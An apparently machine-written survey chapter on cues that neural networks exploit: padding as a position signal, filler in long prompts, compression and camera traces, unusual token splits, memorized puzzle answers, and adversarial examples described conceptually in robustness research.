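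Trained networks retain this information, as Islam, Jia and Bruce found in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020). They trained a small network to turn the internal features of existing image classifiers into a gradient from one side of the image to the other. The gradient was the same for every photograph, so the small network could reproduce it only if the features contained information about position. The correlation between its output and the correct gradient was 0.74 for the classifier VGG-16 and 0.93 for the deeper ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the small network received the photographs themselves.

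Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. In another experiment, Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 with and without padding to outline objects in photographs. The overlap between the predicted and correct regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without, which they took as evidence that the network needed the position information.

In *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020), Murase, Suganuma and Okatani pointed out a flaw in this comparison. Every unpadded layer trims the edges of its input, so removing the padding shrinks VGG-16's final grid of features from 7×7 to 1×1. This loss of detail could explain the lower score even if position played no role.

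*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) therefore also compared zeros with other kinds of padding, which keep the grid the same size. In a five-layer network, the correlation was 0.41 with zeros and 0.21 with padding that mirrors the pixels near the border. This seems to confirm that zeros reveal more about position, but *How Am I Supposed to Pad?* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that such scores varied more between training runs than between kinds of padding.

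Lin and colleagues measured the effect of padding more directly. They cropped images from larger pictures, surrounded each crop with either padding or the original surrounding pixels, and compared the network's features. Averaged over hundreds of images, the differences formed a stable pattern for every kind of padding they tried, even random values. The pattern grew stronger during training. Padding therefore gives networks information about position, but how much the choice of padding matters is less certain.

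#### When position helps and when it misleads

Position can help a network interpret street scenes, where the road is usually at the bottom and the sky at the top. It should not help a network recognise a surface such as gravel, which looks much the same everywhere in the picture. Islam and colleagues tested networks on both tasks in 2021. The street-scene scores measure overlap with the correct regions, and the texture scores are ResNet-50's accuracies on one collection of ground surfaces.

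| Padding | Street scenes, whole image | Street scenes, outermost 5% | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.0% | 72.6% | 81.7% |
| Mirrored pixels | 73.9% | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| None | 69.1% | 63.7% | 76.3% |

They conclude that information about position helps with street scenes and can hurt with textures. The evidence that it helps with street scenes is weak, because padding with zeros scored only 0.1 points higher than padding with mirrored pixels over the whole image, and 0.7 points higher at the edge. Most of the benefit comes from having padding of some kind.

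Murase and colleagues chose a task where position should matter more: outlining the lungs and heart in chest X-rays. They gave networks the coordinates of every pixel as extra input. This raised the score of a small four-layer network from slightly above 0.5 to about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. A larger network scored between 0.96 and 0.97 with or without coordinates, so it could apparently find the organs by their appearance. When the researchers shifted the X-rays sideways, the larger network did worse with coordinates than without them.

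Position misleads networks much more severely when the training data link it to the label. Lin and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a red or a green square was on the left in images with a grey background. In training, both squares were in the upper half of the image for one answer and in the lower half for the other. A network with zero padding got every test image right when this link held, but only 5% right when the researchers reversed it. Without padding, accuracy fell from 100% to 30%, so the network still had some information about position. A wide border that repeated the edge pixels worked best, with 97% accuracy when the link held and 95% when it was reversed.

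Zero padding makes position easy to extract, but the network learns to rely on position only because it predicts the label in training. A developer who can't change the padding can still remove the shortcut by moving the squares around in the training images.

Some problems with zero padding are engineering faults. *Mind the Pad* (2020) reports that some combinations of image size and filter settings make a network apply the padding unevenly, which can create blind spots where an object detector misses small objects. Even without this fault, networks use between 1% and 3% of their capacity on the border, according to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023).

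### Filler that a reader would skip

People easily skip a long blank space or a few pages of unrelated text between a problem and the question about it. Researchers test whether language models can do the same by adding filler to a prompt and leaving the problem unchanged.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into two parts. In one task, the first part gave the values of 50 variables and the second asked for the sum of three of them. They put up to 30,000 tokens of essays, blank space or masked filler between the parts. Masked filler is invisible to the model but still counts towards the position numbers of the tokens after it, so the question appears far from the information needed to answer it.

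The models could usually still find that information. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions word for word at a length of 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Masked filler also did harm, although there was nothing to distract the model:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
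|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Larger models of the time were less sensitive. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly, and their scores on the exam questions fell by 1.0 and 3.9 points respectively. In school mathematics, GPT-4o's score fell by 7.0 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.2.

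Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masked filler is not a fair test of length. In Liu's experiments, one sentence in a long text gave the secret code of an object, and the model had to report the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With about 32,000 tokens of filler, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible but only 48% to 54% when it was masked.

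According to Liu, masking causes the damage by creating a long gap in the position numbers, which the model never encountered in training. If so, the damage comes from an unfamiliar input rather than from length.

Blank space may have a similar problem. Liu gave the same Qwen model exam questions with about 4,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
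| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Of the visible fillers, blank space did by far the most damage. Liu does not establish why, but thousands of consecutive spaces are presumably rare in training data. Blank space had no such effect at about 2,000 tokens.

Neither study shows how much length alone would reduce performance at 30,000 tokens. Liu tested visible neutral text on exam questions only up to about 4,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues used essays, which are ordinary text but could distract the model. Liu does not rule out that length itself harms reasoning.

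Liu also measured distraction by replacing the neutral text with sentences that gave codes for other objects and sometimes a second code for the object in the question. The Qwen model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. Liu could separate the two kinds of sentence only in shorter prompts, where the five models were 97% to 100% accurate without a second code for the object and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one. Sentences about other objects therefore did little harm, and most of the errors came from contradictory codes, which a person could not have resolved either. Reasoning may be easier to disturb, since Liu cites earlier work in which a single irrelevant sentence made models reason worse in short prompts.

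One remedy is to remove the filler before the model starts to reason. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Du and colleagues relate the losses to the distribution of positions in training. On this view, the losses occur because the training data contain too few examples in which a question is far from the information it depends on. Nothing in these experiments suggests that models had learned to associate filler with particular answers.

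### Compression and camera traces in photographs

The JPEG format makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and its settings determine how much is lost. Cameras also leave slight traces in the pixels. People can see blank space but rarely notice either of these effects, while a *vision encoder* can use both. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which other software uses for classification or search.

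Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of how images were processed and captured in the outputs of 47 encoders. They trained a simple classifier to predict from an encoder's output which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had. The classifier was more than 80% accurate for some encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, compared with 17% for guessing. In another test, they covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide its subject and tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine candidates. Accuracy was above 20% for all the encoders trained on captions and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

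Encoders could pick up these traces by accident, or because the traces helped them in training. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. People photograph different subjects in different ways, so camera settings can help predict what a picture shows. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

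To test whether such links cause the sensitivity, the researchers recompressed ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings. Each image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. They then trained a separate network for each of several values of $p$.

At $p=0$, the network's features contained almost no information about compression, but they contained more as $p$ increased. When the link was strong, the network did worse on ordinary test images but better on test images with the same link. Baillargeon and Lamontagne had found the same pattern with the length of reviews. The networks' features also became more informative about resizing and camera manufacturer, which the researchers had not manipulated. The networks had apparently learned to use fine pixel detail in general.

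A trace can be present in an encoder's output without affecting its decisions, so Stojnić and colleagues measured the interference separately. They classified each test image by finding the most similar labelled images. In one condition, labelled images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other condition they swapped the settings. The measure is the difference in accuracy,

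$$\Delta = \lvert A_{\text{agree}} - A_{\text{conflict}} \rvert,$$

which would be zero for an encoder that ignored compression. It grew as the link in the training data became stronger.

In ordinary training data the effect can be small. For a network trained on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, the difference was 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, which the researchers describe as comparable to training on the original ImageNet. The test is also more extreme than most real situations, because every labelled image either agrees or conflicts. The result for generated pictures is odd, since no camera took them and the researchers had compressed them all in the same way. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had imitated traces in its own training data.

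Researchers repeated the test for camera settings with three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. The link between settings and subject was stronger than usual in one set, normal in another and weaker in the third. Stronger links led to more interference when an encoder had to match photographs of the same object taken with different types of camera.

These traces are cues because they enter the data through the way people take and process photographs and then help the network predict the label. Blurring the training images and randomly changing or removing their colours made a network less sensitive to these traces. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, although the blurring and colour changes may also have helped in other ways. However, networks that were more sensitive to fine detail were better at detecting generated images.

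### Different token splits of the same text

The way a tokenizer splits text also leaves a trace that readers can't see. The word "cat" may be a single token, but a vocabulary that contains the shorter pieces can also represent it as "c" and "at", or as three letters. A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way every time, so the training data contain only one of these versions. Any other split is out of distribution, even though the text looks identical.

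Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models English text with random splits or with every character as a separate token, and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, did the same with six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its normal score each model lost on average:

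| Study and model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, Qwen 3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B lost about twice as much in the second study, but the two studies used different tasks as well as different languages. Within their own data, Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

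Most of the models did surprisingly well, given that they had never trained on such splits. Zheng and colleagues traced this ability to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. Before that stage, models given single characters wrote misspelled nonsense such as "haviin", although they sometimes seemed to understand the question. The researchers think that both tuned and untuned models treat the unusual splits as spelling mistakes. An untuned model, which has only learned to continue text, would then imitate the mistakes, while a tuned model would not, because it has learned to answer in a separate turn.

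A tokenizer's usual way of splitting text isn't always the best one. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters raised accuracy in counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. This modest gain fits Uzan and Pinter's finding that tokenization explains little of the difficulty models have with this task.

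Outside experiments, unusual splits can arise when developers change a tokenizer after training, for example to cover a new language better. The model depends on the old splits because of its training data, but the developers' change causes the mismatch. Ghosh and Jyothi reduced the losses by briefly training models on text with many different splits, and training on such text in English alone also helped in other languages.

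## Familiar wording that triggers a remembered answer

Famous riddles and logic puzzles appear on many websites in nearly the same words, usually with the answer close by. A language model trained on those pages can learn to go straight from the wording to the answer, without using the conditions the puzzle states. If someone changes one condition and leaves the other words alone, the model can still give the old answer, which may now be wrong.

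### A puzzle that becomes easy when one digit changes

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about an island that has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, the island loses one of each and gains two maroon ones. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, and the other two differences change by 3. The other kinds of meeting work the same way, so each difference always leaves the same remainder when divided by 3. If every chameleon ended up one colour, there would be none of the other two, and the difference between those two would be 0. Some pair of colours would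 therefore have to start with a difference divisible by 3, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is divisible by 3.

Changing the 13 to 15 makes the number of purple chameleons equal to the number of yellow ones. Each purple one can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. Malek and colleagues call this kind of trivialized version an "unpuzzle". The two texts differ by only two characters, the digit and an extra question mark at the end that looks like a typing error.

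OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered the easy version with the kind of argument that the original needs. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and found that the total leaves no remainder when divided by 3. Its argument was that the chameleons could all turn maroon because that outcome leaves no remainder either. The answer is right, so a test that scores only final answers would count it as a success, but the argument doesn't support it. A remainder that never changes can rule an outcome out but can't show that any series of meetings leads there.

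### Easy versions of 97 famous puzzles

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote an easy version of each by hand, changing as little of the text as possible. Four people graded the answers of ten models:

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
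| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the originals but got 36 of the 97 easy versions wrong. The three models whose scores fell least (o3, o1 and DeepSeek R1) all reason at length before they answer.

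To find out whether the models were remembering the original puzzles, the graders also checked eight models' solutions for assumptions or steps that belonged to the originals. They found such material in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original's. Recalled material appeared in about 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36.

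### Separating memory from inability

A model that recalls an old solution might have failed the easy version anyway, so Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the easy versions to new settings. Two language models rewrote them, and the researchers checked the results and sometimes edited them. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair up as the purple and yellow chameleons did, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. A model misled by the wording should do better in the new setting, while a model that can't do the reasoning should fail in both.

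The table shows seven of the nine models in this experiment:

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions | Easy versions in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. Five points is only about three of the 64 puzzles, so the agreement between the models is more convincing than any single model's result. On these puzzles, o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals, so the familiar wording seems to have done it little harm.

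These percentages are not comparable with those for all 97 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 6 originals in the full set but about 18 in this subset of 64, so the two figures cannot come from the same answers graded the same way. The 64 puzzles have short answers that a program can check, so automatic grading may explain the difference.

Rewording raised o1's score by only 9 points, even though about a third of its solutions to the full set were both wrong and contaminated by the original puzzle. Perhaps o1 sometimes recalled the old puzzle despite the new setting. Some of the recalled material may also have accompanied errors that o1 would have made anyway. Even in the new setting, o1 got 41% of the easy problems wrong, and familiar wording can't easily explain all of those errors.

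### Altered puzzles that are themselves unclear

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 versions with different answers. They use "phantom recall" to mean confidently giving a memorized solution that no longer fits the altered puzzle. In one version, a man has to measure out four litres of water, but one of his jugs already contains exactly four. He doesn't need to pour anything, but a model answered that he needs one pour.

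The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, three human graders found that o3 was right 59.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

But some of the altered puzzles are hard to interpret. In a classic problem, ants at the three corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The familiar puzzle may have caused this reading, but a person could also take such an odd phrase for a misprint.

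Another puzzle describes a dog that crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, which would not occur to everyone. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recognized that some of their questions were too open and rewrote 43 to limit the possible answers. They changed this one to ask whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald. Even so, o3's error rate of about 40% on the 149 puzzles is not a good estimate of how often it fails on trivial questions.

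Comparing two models on the same questions largely avoids this problem. Of the 149 puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The Gemini model with longer reasoning solved 33 that the other Gemini model missed, and the other solved 18 that it missed. For the Claude models, the corresponding figures were 37 and 25. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so longer reasoning may not account for the whole advantage.

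Warning a model about the problem helped only a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five smaller open models to read each question twice, avoid memorized solutions and make no assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but the best of the five still got 44% of the puzzles wrong.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is the day after he arrived.

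Nine models answered each question ten times, each time giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. None used extended reasoning. A hundred adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. Any answer that logically solved the problem counted as correct, even if it was not the one the researchers intended.

The last column shows how many of the 30 genuine riddles each model could recall almost word for word. To measure this, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it exactly.

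| | Genuine riddles | Versions without the trick | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
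| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The people did well on the plain questions but often missed the trick in the genuine riddles, usually because they took the riddle literally. The models made the opposite mistake, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions came from a far-fetched interpretation of a plain question.

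The comparison between people and models on genuine riddles is uneven. Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, only 8 of 600, but could not do the same for the models. The human score of 50.5% therefore shows roughly how well people work riddles out, while the models' 84.9% includes riddles they had effectively seen before.

When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is a correlation, but simple explanations such as model quality don't fit, because a better model should do better on both versions. The contrast is therefore good evidence that the models were retrieving remembered answers.

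However, a model can remember a riddle and still answer altered versions of it correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved almost as many, but it scored 86.0% on the altered versions, compared with 34.6% for Opus. Fascendini and colleagues do not establish why the two models differed.

The altered riddles have flaws. One original mentions a railroad crossing and asks whether you can spell "that" without any R's. The trick is that "that" refers to the word itself. The altered version asks about T's instead, and the expected answer is no, because "that" contains a T. But a person who thinks "that" means "railroad crossing" would reasonably answer yes, so the altered question still depends on the wordplay. A few such items can't explain a drop of 34 points, especially since people got four fifths of the altered versions right.

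#### Whether expecting a trick is a mistake

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that it is rational for the models to expect a trick, because almost every text that looks like a riddle contains one. A question such as "How is this possible?" also suggests that something needs explaining, even when nothing does.

The objection explains why training produces the behaviour, but the answers are still wrong. Every shortcut in this field is a reasonable guess given the training distribution. Expecting a trick helps when a question is ambiguous, but the altered riddles usually include the condition that removes the trick. For example, the cowboy in the altered riddle leaves on Monday, so a reader who notices that word has nothing to solve.

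### Where newer models stand

The 2025 puzzle studies tested only models from that year or earlier. SimpleBench, a set of everyday questions that include deliberate tricks, gives some idea of the progress since then. Its title in 2024 described it as a test on which people without special training outscored the leading models. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 81.9%, against 83.7% for a group of nine people, a gap too small to mean much with so few people.

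*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, also measures consistency. It has 544 simple questions in 136 families. Each family has four versions that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout, and sometimes in the answer. Of the 18 models tested in November 2026, the top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four attempts each.

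Part of that fall is arithmetic, since one mistake in 16 attempts fails the whole family. If the errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were scattered at random, its single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would give

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70,$$

or 70% of families. It actually passed 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Giving it four attempts at each question and counting the best one raised its score by only 0.1 points. Weaker models were less consistent from one attempt to the next, and across all 18 about half the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

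Small changes in a question can still matter a great deal. A model that failed one version usually solved the others. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had errors in only one of the four versions. Several models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 errors.

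#### Most of the remaining errors are visual

Most of this sensitivity to small changes in the DeepMind test comes from failures to perceive an image correctly, rather than from familiar wording. Such failures, which include misjudging a position or miscounting partly hidden objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers. Familiar images can also mislead models. Fascendini and colleagues cite work by Tomer Ullman in which models reported an optical illusion in pictures that only resembled one. But nothing suggests that this explains many of the errors in this test.

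In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. These were under 1% of all responses from the 18 models. Most of the questions had nothing to do with famous puzzles, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail on altered ones. They are also approximate, because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the labels. A second model agreed with it about the main cause in 84% of cases.

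People also accept false premises. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty connected with an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

#### Gains from longer reasoning and newer models

Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning, which is a cleaner comparison than the one between o3 and GPT-4o. The table shows the share of families that Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly on all 16 attempts:

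| Type of question | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Position and space | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Longer reasoning helped this model most with text and symbols, where it can reread the conditions and check its steps. The reasoning and language questions are most similar to the altered puzzles, but there are only 18 families of them, and the benefit varied between models. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 34.5% to 78.1% on these questions, while GPT-6 Astra gained 3.3 points from a starting score of 85.6%.

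Newer models have improved quickly on the test as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54.2% of the families, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of seven earlier models failed, so those seven score lower than they would on a random set of easy questions. The two OpenAI models were not among the seven, so the selection did not directly lower their scores.

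### Memory and reasoning in the same model

Malek and colleagues conclude that language models imitate their training data rather than truly reason. The evidence fits much better with a narrower claim by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, that the models can remember reasoning but often fail to reason again when the puzzle changes.

The experiment with new settings is the strongest evidence that familiar wording does harm, but it also counts against the broader claim that models can only retrieve stored answers. The questions about football fans had no famous solution to recite, so such a model should have done worse on them. Yet all nine models did better, and o3 solved 80% of the questions. Kelly and colleagues also point to AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. No model could have retrieved those proofs from its training data, because nobody had found them.

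It's more plausible that a recalled solution competes with a new one, and that the model doesn't always check whether the recalled solution fits. This would explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro could remember so many riddles and still answer most of the altered ones correctly, and why models that reason for longer, and so have more chances to notice the changed condition, tend to do better. But o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason at length, still repeated the original solution almost unchanged, with a wrong answer, in about a fifth each of Malek and colleagues' easy puzzles.

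In practice, how often this happens matters more than the disagreement about whether it counts as "true reasoning". Someone who asks a model about a real situation that resembles a textbook problem needs an answer to their actual question. If the model recalls the textbook answer and it doesn't fit, the person gets a wrong answer, even if the model could have worked out the right one.

It remains unclear how often the newest models make this mistake. The latest altered-riddle results come from models without extended reasoning, and the DeepMind test has few questions of this kind. Running the old puzzles again would not settle the question, because later models may have trained on them, as seems to have happened with the question about the letters in "strawberry". Malek and colleagues put their easy versions online, and Fascendini and colleagues printed all their altered riddles with the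 answers. A model could then correctly answer the altered chameleon puzzle because it has memorized that version too.

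## How an attacker can use a cue

Someone who knows which cue a model relies on can write inputs in which that cue points to the wrong answer. An *adversarial example* is an input chosen or altered to make a model fail while the right answer stays clear to people. Most research on them concerns image changes too small for people to see. Defences against those changes may not protect against padding or a misleading phrase.

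### Small changes and changes that keep the meaning

In a *small-change attack*, the attacker may alter every part of the input, but only slightly. If $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\ell$ the loss of a model $f$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $\lVert\delta\rVert$, its *norm*, measures its size. The images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a *norm ball*. One common choice of norm is the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, researchers usually allow a max norm of up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. Another common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

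In a *same-meaning attack*, the change can be as large as the attacker likes, provided that people would still give the same answer. If $O(x)$ is the answer people give, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x':\; O(x') = O(x)} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big).$$

An attacker can use a cue by padding a review with empty sentences or by adding comments to program code. Bian and colleagues used such comments to reverse CodeBERT's ranking of flawed and repaired functions.

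The two-feature model, with a cue of size 1 and content of size 0.3, shows why protection against small changes does not carry over. Trained without conflicting examples, it has weights proportional to $(1, 0.3)$, which give an agreeing example a margin of $1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 1.09$. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.1 lowers this by at most

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.3) = 0.13,$$

so the model is provably right under every such attack on an agreeing example. An attacker who reverses the cue and leaves the content alone brings the margin to $-1 + 0.09 = -0.91$, and the model is wrong every time. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover that change.

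The same gap exists in real data. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares every CIFAR-10 test image with a rotated, scaled and shifted copy. Each copy looks much the same as the original to a person, but none falls within the usual norm balls. Because of this gap, *TSS* (2020) develops separate guarantees for changes such as rotation and brightness. The mismatch is even clearer for text, because there is no obvious way to subtract a 40-word review from a 400-word one.

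A norm ball can also include changes that alter what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. They then looked for changes within that limit that turned one digit into another to people. Because the model kept its guaranteed answer even when people saw a different digit, it agreed with them on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing.

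Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a perfect measure of distance between images is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a measure would always put images with the same right answer closer together than images with different answers, so a program could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that robustness guarantees for norm balls are a minimal requirement where security matters. That seems right as long as the ball is small enough that every input in it has the same correct answer. A model that fails on invisible changes is easy to attack, but a guarantee against such changes does not show how the model handles a padded text.

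### Cues too faint for people to see

Researchers took some years to link cues to small-change attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation based on arithmetic instead. In its best-known example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people can't notice.

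They argued that networks behave much like linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If each value has a weight of size 0.01, moving every value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score raises it by about 5.9. Moving them in random directions would typically change the score by only 0.015, because most of the effects cancel. This is why a network can classify images correctly despite random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses a change of the same size. On handwritten digits, such an attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

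The arithmetic explains how tiny changes add up, but not why networks give weight to patterns that people can't see. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, those patterns really do help to predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change:

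$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0,$$

where $f(x)$ is now the value of the feature. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

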